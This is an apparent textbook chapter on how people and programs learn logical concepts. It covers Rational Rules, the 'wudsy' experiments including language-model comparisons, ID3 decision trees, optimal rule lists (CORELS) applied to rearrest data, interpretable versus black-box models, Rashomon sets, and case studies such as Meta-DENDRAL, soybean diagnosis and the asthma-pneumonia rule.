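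| blue, square, small, striped (non-member) | none | 0% | 7% | 15% |

The prototype ranks highest because all four rules accept it, even though the model stores no prototype and each rule treats all its members alike. Goodman and colleagues think that each person ends up with one or a few rules drawn at random from this distribution. An object would then seem more typical to someone if it satisfied all of that person's rules.

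### How well Rational Rules fits

The Rational Rules model explained 98% of the variance in people's average answers for Medin and Schaffer's objects. RULEX also explained 98%, and an early exemplar model explained 96%. Rational Rules had one adjustable number, b, while the other two models had at least four. Rational Rules also explained 85% of the variance in how often each pattern of individual answers occurred, against 86% for RULEX. Averages are a much weaker test than these patterns, because a model that has the exact average for every object but treats a person's answers as independent of one another explains only 24% of the variance in the patterns.

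Rational Rules also matches the classic order of difficulty for the six types, with error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for Types I to VI at b = 3. At b = 1, Type II becomes harder than Types III to V, as it is for rhesus monkeys. ALCOVE shows the same reversal when its attention learning is switched off. Goodman and colleagues were unsure whether the reversal in their model is meaningful or a coincidence.

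Hand-picked concepts may suit some models better than others, so another experiment used random examples. The 47 students saw drawings of amoebas with seven two-valued attributes, giving 128 possible amoebas. They studied three to six members of a species and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, then sorted all 128. With the same parameters for every student, the model made a student's full set of answers on a typical run about 10¹⁵ times as probable as guessing would. Most students seem to have used rules about only one or two attributes.

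In one run, a rule about a single attribute fitted all five examples. The student instead sorted 97% of the amoebas by a different attribute, although sorting that way got one of the five examples wrong. The rule that fitted all five examples agreed with only half of the student's answers, so knowing it would not have helped predict them.

### Which logical operations people seem to use

Goodman and colleagues chose disjunctive normal form for convenience. Piantadosi and colleagues compared it with other ways of building rules. They recruited 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of the alien word "wudsy", which could stand for any of 108 concepts. Each participant saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, marked the shapes in each set that seemed wudsy, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. Each concept had two sequences of sets. The researchers fitted each model to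 people's answers on one sequence and scored it on the other.

Researchers began with concepts that can be expressed with "and", "or" and "not". A single operation, "not both", can express all of these concepts, but it makes some formulas much longer. For example, "red or round" becomes "not both (not both red and red) and (not both round and round)". Different choices of operations therefore lead to different predictions about how people will learn.

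| Model | Variance in people's answers explained |
|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% |
| "and", "or", "not" | 87% |
| "not both" only | 84% |
| the first row's five operations, with no preference for short rules | 77% |
| exemplar model | 55% |
| single attributes, with no way to combine them | 54% |

The data did not distinguish the top two rows from each other or from disjunctive normal form. They count against "not both" as people's basic operation and support the idea that people prefer short rules. The exemplar model's low score is harder to interpret because the model compared whole sets of shapes, which ALCOVE does not do, and because the researchers had chosen the concepts for being well described by logical rules.

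Simple Boolean logic can't express most of the 108 concepts, because whether a shape is wudsy depends on the other shapes in its set. Under the rule "the largest", for example, a medium red square is wudsy next to a small circle but not next to a large one, and no formula about the square's own attributes can give both answers. First-order logic can express such rules because it adds the quantifiers "there is an object" and "every object". For example, "same shape as a blue object" becomes "there is an object that is blue and has the same shape as this one".

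Across all the concepts, the best model with quantifiers explained 66% of the variance, compared with 59% for the best model without them. Adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is a colour that every object has", made the fit worse. Piantadosi and colleagues note that people can certainly think such thoughts, and that this result concerns what people find natural to learn in this kind of task.

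People never learned many of these concepts, and their mistakes suggest that they often settled on a simpler, similar one. If the rule was "blue, and another object has the same shape", they might have learned "blue", which usually gives the right answer. The participants also described what they thought "wudsy" meant, but the researchers found these descriptions too ambiguous to analyse. For example, people wrote "tallest" both when ties counted and when they did not.

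### Language models as models of people

The designers of all these models decided beforehand how the model would represent a concept. Nobody does this for a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. Alyssa Loo, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman tested such networks on the wudsy task in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, describing the shapes in words ("medium blue rectangle"). Of their 112 rules, 34 need only Boolean logic and 78 need more. In their first experiment, several language models sorted the objects about as accurately as people.

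In the second, they asked the language model GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new set. They compared its rules with the most probable rules of the Bayesian model that Piantadosi and colleagues had used, which works like Rational Rules but has quantifiers. After the last set, GPT-4 had the right Boolean rule in 44.1% of cases and the Bayesian model in 82.4%. On the other rules, the Bayesian model succeeded in 22.7% of cases and GPT-4 in none. GPT-4 tended to string together the objects it had seen:

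| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Bayesian model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| not a circle | triangle or rectangle | not a circle |
| blue or small | small, and a triangle or rectangle | blue or small |
| circle or blue, but not both | circle, and either large green or medium yellow | circle if and only if yellow or green |
| circle and blue | large and blue | larger than itself |

In the last row, the Bayesian model's rule labeled nothing as wudsy, since no object is larger than itself. This matched 91% of the labels because blue circles were rare.

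GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules 96.3% of the time on the Boolean concepts. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels and the rule have a common source. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first and the labels afterwards in the same reply, so it may only have been applying the rule it had just written. Its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was 93.4% when it had to state a rule and 98.7% when it did not. Hislop's subjects also did worse on the harder tasks when they had to state a rule first.

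The third experiment used Gemma, a smaller model whose weights are public. The researchers adjusted about 2% of its parameters so that its probability of answering "true" matched the share of people who had called the object wudsy. Gemma then explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers on sequences it had not seen, more than the Bayesian model did. A copy of Gemma trained on the correct labels instead was more accurate but explained only 57.6%, so the close fit did not come just from learning the rules. When Gemma learned a rule, it usually made the same mistakes as people while learning it. The Bayesian model learned more rules, including some that people generally failed to learn, but its answers while learning them often differed from people's.

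The new sequences used the same 112 rules, so Gemma might have memorised something about each one. The fourth experiment therefore left 20 rules out of training, and the fit on those 20 was about as good. But training had almost no effect on two further rules, about the majority and minority colours in a set, so what Gemma had learned carried over only to rules made of familiar parts.

### What a good fit leaves open

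The language model's close fit is strong evidence that it can predict people's answers, but weaker evidence about how people reach them. Two percent of Gemma's roughly seven billion parameters is well over a hundred million, while the best model in the 2016 comparison with quantifiers had 41. Testing on new sequences and new rules guards against memorising, but it does not show what the parameters represent.

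Loo and colleagues say that their results are compatible with several explanations. The language model may use the same logical operations as the Bayesian model but search for rules differently, search the same way with different operations, or differ in both. The rules it states do not show which explanation is correct, because it has to state them in English. The "or" in "large or blue" may be the logical "or", or something close to it that behaves differently in some cases.

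They also suggest that people may build long lists of cases, as GPT-4 did, and may not strongly prefer short rules. Nobody can check this against the wudsy data, because the participants' descriptions were too ambiguous to use.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people and language models on the number game, in which the learner sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which others belong. People switched between mathematical rules and similarity and could generalise from a single number, while the models relied more on rules and needed more examples. A model that matches people closely on the wudsy task may therefore match them less well where similarity matters more.

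## Programs that learn readable rules, tested on data

The models in those comparisons had to reproduce people's answers. Other programs only have to find a good rule and write it in a form that people can read, but some of the earliest took their methods from psychology. Sammut recounts that in 1963 Pennypacker, a master's student, wrote a program that learned "and" rules by conservative focusing, a strategy that Bruner and colleagues had described. *Experiments in Induction* (Hunt, Marin and Stone, 1966) presented the Concept Learning System (CLS), which built decision trees. CLS counted both the cost of measuring an attribute and the cost of misclassifying an object, and it looked several steps ahead before choosing which attribute to test.

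Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, traces a family of tree-building programs, including Quinlan's ID3, back to CLS. Quinlan developed ID3 in response to a challenge from the AI researcher Donald Michie to tell from simple patterns on a chessboard whether the side with a knight would lose to the side with a rook within a set number of moves. There was also a practical need for such programs, because engineers got the rules for the expert systems of the time by interviewing specialists. This produced only a few rules a day, and a complex system could need thousands.

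### Fourteen Saturday mornings

Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, each labelled by whether the weather suits some unnamed activity:

| Morning | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | hot | high | no | no |
| 2 | sunny | hot | high | yes | no |
| 3 | overcast | hot | high | no | yes |
| 4 | rain | mild | high | no | yes |
| 5 | rain | cool | normal | no | yes |
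| 6 | rain | cool | normal | yes | no |
| 7 | overcast | cool | normal | yes | yes |
| 8 | sunny | mild | high | no | no |
| 9 | sunny | cool | normal | no | yes |
| 10 | rain | mild | normal | no | yes |
| 11 | sunny | mild | normal | yes | yes |
| 12 | overcast | mild | high | yes | yes |
| 13 | overcast | hot | normal | no | yes |
| 14 | rain | mild | high | yes | no |

ID3 starts with the attribute that most reduces uncertainty about the label. It measures uncertainty by entropy. For a group with p positive and n negative examples, where a = p/(p + n) and b = n/(p + n), the entropy in bits is

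−a log₂ a − b log₂ b.

It is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they split evenly. Nine of the 14 mornings are suitable, so the entropy is 0.940 bits. Splitting by outlook gives five sunny mornings (two suitable), four overcast ones (all suitable) and five rainy ones (three suitable). The sunny and rainy groups each have an entropy of 0.971, and the overcast group has none. The average, weighted by group size, is

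(5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694.

Outlook therefore removes 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits, which Quinlan calls its information gain. The same calculation for the other attributes gives:

| Attribute | Suitable : unsuitable in each group | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| outlook | sunny 2:3, overcast 4:0, rain 3:2 | 0.246 |
| humidity | high 3:4, normal 6:1 | 0.151 |
| wind | calm 6:2, windy 3:3 | 0.048 |
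| temperature | hot 2:2, mild 4:2, cool 3:1 | 0.029 |

ID3 puts outlook at the top of the tree and repeats the procedure within each group. Humidity separates the sunny mornings perfectly, wind separates the rainy ones, and the overcast ones need no further test:

- Outlook?
  - Overcast: suitable.
  - Sunny: is the humidity high?
    - Yes: not suitable.
    - No: suitable.
  - Rain: is it windy?
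    - Yes: not suitable.
    - No: suitable.

As a single Boolean formula, the tree is:

overcast or (sunny and normal humidity) or (rain and not windy)

The tree does not use temperature. The four attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 kinds of morning, of which 22 have no label, so 2²² concepts (about 4.2 million) fit the examples. Quinlan shows a much larger tree that also classifies all 14 mornings correctly, but he prefers the small one because it is more likely to reflect a real pattern. This preference for small trees is ID3's inductive bias.

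The bias worked fairly well on chess. In one version of Michie's problem, 1.4 million positions had only 715 distinct descriptions, 65% of them in the larger class. Trees built from a random fifth of these descriptions classified more than 84% of the rest correctly. But the correct tree for all 715 has about 150 nodes, which few people would want to read.

### Where choosing one attribute at a time goes wrong

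ID3 is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step and never revisits it. This can make the tree larger than necessary when the concept is an exclusive or, such as "red or round, but not both". In the eight-object world, half of all the objects belong to this concept, as do half of the red objects, half of the round ones and half of the large ones. Every attribute therefore has a gain of zero, which gives ID3 no basis for choosing colour over size. If it starts with size, the tree has eight leaves instead of four.

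Errors in the data cause a different problem. If someone mislabels morning 3 as unsuitable, the smallest tree that fits every label grows from 8 nodes to 12. Quinlan's remedy was to split on an attribute only if a statistical test gives high confidence, say 99%, that the attribute is related to the label.

The test makes the program less likely to use an attribute. On the 14 mornings, the test statistic for outlook is about 3.5, but 99% confidence requires 9.2. No other attribute passes either, so with the test, the program would call every morning suitable. It would also never find an exclusive or, because each attribute looks irrelevant on its own.

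Quinlan also added random errors to the attributes. When there were many errors, a tree learned from the corrupted data classified new corrupted objects better than the correct tree did, so the rule that defines a category may not predict best when measurements are unreliable.

### Rule lists

The 14 mornings also fit a short rule list: if sunny and humid, no; if raining and windy, no; otherwise, yes. Rivest gave a fast method for finding lists like this. It looks for a condition whose matching examples all have the same label, makes it the next rule, removes those examples and repeats on the rest.

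Suppose each condition may have only one literal. All the overcast mornings are suitable, so the program can begin with "if overcast, yes". The remaining hot mornings are all unsuitable, so it adds "if hot, no". After that, no single literal picks out mornings that all have the same label, and the program is stuck. Rivest proved that the order of these choices does not affect whether the program succeeds, so no list with one literal per condition fits the data. Allowing two literals per condition solves the problem.

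Lists are also more expressive than other forms with conditions of the same size. A list can express "red and (round or large)" with one literal per rule: if not red, no; if round, yes; if large, yes; otherwise, no. No single "and" or "or" of literals can express this concept. Rivest proved that lists with at most k literals per condition can express every k-DNF, every k-CNF and every decision tree of depth k, as well as some other concepts. In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) corrected a mistake in one step of the proof.

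Rivest's method works only if some list fits every example, and with noisy data there may be none. It also does nothing to keep the list short.

### Rule lists with a proof that nothing scores better

For decades most programs for noisy data built their trees and lists greedily, so nobody could tell how far the result was from the best possible one. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, a program that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. It gives each list the score

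(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

and looks for the lowest. The final "otherwise" doesn't count as a rule. The user chooses λ, the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the examples to be worth adding.

The choice of λ determines which list is best. These are the scores for the Saturday mornings if each condition may have one or two literals:

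| λ | No rules: always "yes" (5 wrong) | If sunny and humid, no; otherwise, yes (2 wrong) | Full two-rule list (0 wrong) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.357 | 0.193 | 0.100 | two rules |
| 0.15 | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.300 | one rule |
| 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.393 | 0.500 | no rules |

There are 47 possible conditions, which make 2,162 lists with two different conditions and 97,290 with three. CORELS avoids scoring most of them. Suppose λ = 0.05 and the program has found the two-rule list that scores 0.10. Penalties alone give any other list with two or more rules a score of at least 0.10, so the program can discard them all. It only has to check the 47 one-rule lists, and the best of these scores 0.193, so no list scores below 0.10.

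The program also uses the mistakes in the opening rules to discard lists. Later rules can't correct a wrong label, so the mistakes and penalties so far add up to a minimum score for every list that begins the same way. For example, "if windy, no" gets three mornings wrong, so any list that starts with it scores at least 3/14 + 0.05 = 0.264. Once the program has found a list that scores 0.10, it can drop every list that starts with that rule.

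Two further shortcuts speed up the search on real data. If several lists start with the same conditions in different orders, the program keeps only the best order. And if two people have identical attributes but different outcomes, every list must get one of them wrong, so the program can add that mistake to the minimum score in advance. On the rearrest data described below, CORELS took about a minute with both shortcuts. It took about nine minutes without the first, and without the second it ran out of memory after more than two hours. CORELS usually found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no list was better.

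### Predicting rearrest

The rearrest data cover 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities scored before trial in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. The positive examples are the 46% who faced a new criminal charge within two years. At λ = 0.005, CORELS produced this list:

- If aged 18–20 and male, yes.
- Otherwise, if aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences, yes.
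- Otherwise, if more than three prior offences, yes.
- Otherwise, no.

| | Rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | age, sex, number of prior offences | a questionnaire with over 130 questions |
| Form | three rules and a default | a score from 1 to 10, from a secret formula |
| Counts as "yes" | any of the three rules applies | a score of 5 or more |
| Accuracy on people left out of training | 66.5% | 66.0% |

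The difference is much smaller than the variation between test groups, so the two are about equally accurate. Neither is very accurate, since predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other learning methods, including random forests, which combine many trees, and found no significant differences in accuracy. The data probably leave out most of what decides whether someone faces a new charge, and if so, a more complicated rule would be little more accurate.

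Anyone can check the list by hand and dispute its rules. For example, it gives "yes" for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences and "no" for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Few people would choose that difference deliberately. Presumably the data contain too few women like the 19-year-old for a rule covering them to outweigh the penalty for adding it. A reader can also see that the list predicts new charges, which depend on policing as well as on what people do.

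A readable rule can still be unfair. Both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black people than for white people. The list uses no information about race, but the Black people in these data were younger on average and had longer criminal records. Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate the list's fairness more easily, not that the list is fair.

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, did the same for trees with a program called GOSDT, which penalizes a tree for each leaf. There are far more trees than lists of the same depth, and finding the best tree is intractable in general. GOSDT saves work by detecting when different series of tests lead to the same group of examples, so it has to find the best subtree for that group only once.

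*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on a standard test problem called Monk 2, the widely used greedy program CART built a tree with 16 leaves, while GOSDT, which proves its tree is optimal, built one with nine. At that time, optimal-tree programs could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes/no attributes in about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a faster version of GOSDT that uses a large, accurate model to guess where the good splits are.

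### The case for models readable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on both CORELS and GOSDT, argues that people should not use a black box to make decisions about matters like bail or medical treatment and then rely on a second program to explain it. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader does not know which. A rule list avoids this problem because the rules people read are the ones used to make the decisions.

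Rudin also denies that making a model readable usually lowers its accuracy when the attributes mean something to people. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they do not know whether one would have been good enough. That is a strong point against COMPAS, because a list that anyone can apply in seconds matched its accuracy.

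The argument is weaker for images and text. No single pixel shows whether a photograph contains a cat, and a formula over thousands of pixels would be unreadable even if each literal were clear. Neural networks dominate these tasks because they build their own attributes. Rudin lists computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes, and such models exist. Some compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and show the user the matches. But a network still computes the similarity, and the user can only guess what makes two parts similar by its measure.

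Opaque attributes can also turn up in ordinary tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from Prior Labs, a company that builds models for tables, reports tests on 40 datasets that each have a column of pictures or free text. For models that cannot read text or pictures, a neural network turns each entry into a long series of numbers, and a further step compresses these to 30. CORELS could learn from those numbers and might produce "if number 7 is above 0.3, yes". The rule would be short, and the program would follow it exactly, but nobody could say what it meant. People need to understand a rule's literals as well as its form.

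### How much accuracy readable models lose

Benchmarks with many datasets give a broader picture than the rearrest data alone. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 tables by Elo, the rating system from chess. The leading method, a neural network, scored 1,569. Linear models, which add up weighted attributes, scored 919 after they were tuned and combined. A gap of 650 points means the linear models would win about one comparison in 43. In November 2026, linear models were still near the bottom of the rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), slightly below a random forest with default settings.

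Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method that is always slightly worse can get a very low rating. TabArena also measures how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset. On average, it was about 31% lower than the linear models' error, so the gap is large on this measure too. But linear models are not the strongest readable option. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists explainable boosting machines among TabArena's methods. These learn a separate curve for each attribute and add up the results, so a person can inspect each curve.

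*XNNTab* (2025) compares actual scores on seven datasets. The measure is macro F1, which gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1:

| Dataset | Best black box | Decision tree | Logistic regression | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.601 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 | 0.878 |
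| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 | 0.955 |

On AD, CH and CR, either the tree or logistic regression (a linear model for classification) comes within 0.03 of the best black box. On GE the gap is 0.19. XNNTab is a neural network, and a second program splits its internal activity into many features, each described by a rule. XNNTab comes within 0.02 of the best black box on six of the seven datasets. It is readable only if the rules describe the features accurately.

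Another comparison found a smaller loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research, where trees and rule lists were only somewhat less accurate than large combinations of models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations did best. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not help predict which one would do best. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable method. The results suggest that someone who needs a readable yes-or-no rule should try several forms.

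The strongest models for tables have also changed since Rudin wrote. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained once, largely on artificial tables. Given a new table of labelled examples, it predicts the missing labels without further training. In September 2026 TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on TabArena, and every method in the top ten was either a foundation model or a heavily optimised combination of many models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared an earlier TabPFN with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small trees. On 49 classification datasets, TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost scored 0.828.

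These models do not always perform best. Prior Labs found that its model matched tuned conventional neural networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but that the networks did better on very large tables and when the test cases came from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four of eight medical datasets and lower on the other four, where it trailed by at most 0.033. Differences of two or three points are thus common among black boxes too, so a readable model that trails by that much is still competitive.

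A foundation model is even harder to read than an ordinary network. Its weights are the same for every table, so what it has learned about one table depends on the labelled examples it receives, which can number a million. There is no separate rule to extract. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) tries to keep this approach but make each prediction with a linear rule that holds near the case being predicted. A reader would then get many local rules but no single statement of the concept.

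Readable models, at least trees and linear models, are therefore less accurate than black boxes on many tables, though on some the loss is close to zero. Most of these benchmarks also draw their test cases from the same source as the training examples. In Kearns's circus, the rule "has claws" would pass such a test, and a black box that had learned the same shortcut would score just as well. A large part of the case for readable models is that people can spot a bad rule before using it somewhere else, and accuracy scores don't measure this.

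### Many good rules for one dataset

The rearrest list is not good evidence that being male matters for people aged 18 to 20 but not for anyone older. When Angelino and colleagues gave CORELS only age and prior offences, it found a two-rule list (more than three prior offences; or under 25 with two or three) that was about as accurate without using sex.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines the Rashomon set as all trees whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. The user chooses ε, and a value of 0.05 allows scores up to 5% worse than the best.

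The Rashomon set for the Saturday mornings contains only three rule lists, which express two concepts. At λ = 0.15, the best list has one rule and scores 0.293, and ε = 0.05 allows scores up to 0.3075. The only other lists that qualify are the two versions of the two-rule list, which have the same rules in a different order and score 0.300. The two concepts disagree on rainy, windy mornings, which are 6 of the 36 possible kinds of morning.

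CORELS finds the best list by dropping any group of lists whose minimum possible score is no better than the best score so far. The same search can find the whole Rashomon set if it instead drops a group only when that minimum is above the limit. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extended CORELS in this way. The set can be enormous, and many of its members may be the same concept in different forms.

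*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) deals with the duplicates by reducing each tree to a smallest tree that gives the same answer on every input. The method turns each leaf into one artificial example and leaves blank every attribute that the path to the leaf does not test. The Saturday tree would give five examples, one of them "overcast, anything, anything, anything", labelled "yes". An optimal-tree program then looks for the smallest tree that classifies all the examples correctly however the blanks are filled. This is practical for small trees, although the problem is intractable in general.

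The choice between rules that fit the data almost equally well can matter a great deal to one person. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time. Seven runs produced the list above or an equivalent one. The other three added a rule giving "yes" for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Both lists are faithful, but a 24-year-old with two prior offences would get a "yes" or a "no" depending on which tenth of the records was left out.

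Having many rules that are about equally accurate is also useful, because people can choose one that makes sense to a specialist, uses attributes that are cheap to measure, or avoids an attribute they consider unfair. Rudin relies on this in arguing for readable models, because a large set of good models is more likely to include a readable one. But an attribute left out of the chosen rule may still be relevant. In one version of the rearrest experiment, CORELS could use race and never did, yet the errors still differed by race.

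Readers can interpret such results more safely by looking for what all the good rules have in common. Mitchell's program answered only when every rule in the version space agreed, and a person can treat a Rashomon set the same way. All the rearrest lists described here predict "yes" for anyone with more than three prior offences, so that prediction does not depend on which list someone sees. The data do not settle the prediction for the 24-year-old. A version space always contains the true concept if the labels are right and the concept is in the hypothesis space, but a Rashomon set offers no such guarantee, and all its rules can be wrong about the same person.

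## Reports of people inspecting learned rules in practice

Some of the evidence on whether people spot bad rules before using them comes from projects where someone read the learned rules and reported what they found. These reports favour successes, because teams can publish the faults they catch but may never learn of the ones they miss. The reports also rarely include a comparison group, such as a second team working on the same problem with a model that nobody can read.

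### Rules that chemists could check

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. Chemists infer the molecule's structure from these masses, using rules about which bonds tend to break. In the 1960s researchers at Stanford University wrote such rules into a program called DENDRAL. In the 1970s Bruce Buchanan, Tom Mitchell and others built a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, to learn the rules from data.

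The program's examples were molecules of known structure, each paired with its mass spectrum. For each molecule, the program listed the breaks that could explain the recorded masses. It then searched for patterns of atoms that surrounded those breaks, starting with very general patterns and adding conditions. If a rule predicted a fragment that the spectrum lacked, that was evidence against the rule. Mitchell tried candidate elimination on this problem.

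One rule of this kind concerns amines, which contain nitrogen. If a chain of carbon atoms starts at the nitrogen atom, the chain tends to break between its first and second carbon. Chemists already knew this rule, so they could see that the program was right. Meta-DENDRAL then produced rules for three related families of steroids that had no published rules. The team, which included the chemist Carl Djerassi, reported the new rules in a chemistry journal in 1976.

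Recovering known rules was a real test of Meta-DENDRAL, but the check on its new rules was weaker because it relied partly on chemists who had helped build the program. Chemists had also supplied the properties of atoms and bonds that the program combined into rules. It never invented new properties, so it is not surprising that chemists could read the results. The success also does not show whether a chemist working through the same spectra by hand would have found the same rules.

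### Soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from experts with learning them from examples. Each example was a diseased plant with a plant pathologist's diagnosis. The attributes were things a grower could check without a microscope, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves and seeds. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes PLANT/ds, a program that later used both sets of rules.

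The learner produced its rules from a few hundred examples. For the other set, pathologists described how they made each diagnosis, and the researchers gave the most important symptoms a weight of 0.8 and the confirming ones 0.2. The learned rules did better on 340 test cases:

| | Learned rules | Experts' rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 97.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct diagnosis among the suggestions | 100% | 96.9% |
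| No diagnosis | 0% | 2.1% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.64 | 2.90 |

Textbooks repeat a story that the expert was so impressed that he adopted the learned rules in place of his own.

The learned rules are less reassuring when read closely. The rule for purple seed stain has two clauses joined by "or". One has eight conditions, including purple seeds. The other has only three (normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size), none of which involves purple seeds. Presumably this clause worked because no other disease in the examples fitted those conditions, just as "has claws" was enough to pick out the lions in Kearns's circus.

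Chakrabarti (2009), in *Simple data mining examples and datasets*, gives two learned rules for a root disease that differ in one condition. One requires normal leaves and the other requires leaves that are not malformed. Normal leaves are never malformed, so the second rule covers every plant the first does. This makes the first rule redundant, which a casual reader could easily miss.

The experts' score of 71.8% measures how well their stated rules reproduced pathologists' diagnoses, which are the kind the experts make themselves. It does not mean that they misdiagnosed more than a quarter of the plants. Like Hislop's subjects, they may have been better at sorting than at explaining how they sorted.

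Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, tested this gap with students who graded about 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale and then wrote rules to match their own grades. Only 14 of the 39 who did the grading finished the rules to their satisfaction. On grades held back for testing, the students' rules had an average squared error of 1.27, compared with 0.32 for neural networks trained on each student's other grades. The students were not experts and the rules were first drafts, but the result suggests that a learning program can easily outperform rules people write down. Ben-David and Mandel also point out that the soybean learner had started with some knowledge taken from experts, and that nobody, as far as they knew, had repeated the comparison with other programs or other people.

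Marion Edwards tried to reproduce the soybean results from the public copy of the data but could not, even for simple rules. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed Edwards's notes on to the people who kept the data. The public copy differed from the original, and 144 of its cases described the plant's stem as both normal and lodged, meaning bent over. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped "yes" and "no".

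Edwards also found errors in the published rules. For one leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or heavier rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or lighter rainfall. The experts' rule for a root disease required light rainfall, although all ten public cases had heavy rainfall. If PLANT/ds used the rules as printed, mistakes like these may partly explain the experts' low score. All the rules were readable, but finding the errors required comparing them with each other and with the data.

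### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s a project in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its records covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods, including a rule learner and a neural network. They trained the models on 9,847 patients, using 46 attributes such as age, heart rate and whether the patient had asthma, and tested them on the other 4,352.

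Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It generated hundreds of if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, high risk", and then selected some of them. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program compared the total strength of each side. Calling a patient low risk by mistake could cost a life, so the researchers could make that error count for more than the opposite one:

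| Weight on a wrong "low risk" | Test patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 of 4,305 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 of 2,926 | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 of 1,521 | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 of 287 | 16.9% |

The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients called low risk. The program reached that rate at a weight of 30, but its accuracy was then only 44.6%, whereas calling every patient low risk would have been 89.6% accurate.

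*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset the rule learner learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

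Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care. If all of them received intensive care, the records would show a 5% death rate, less than half the average. A program that sent these patients home because of that low rate would take away the treatment that produced it.

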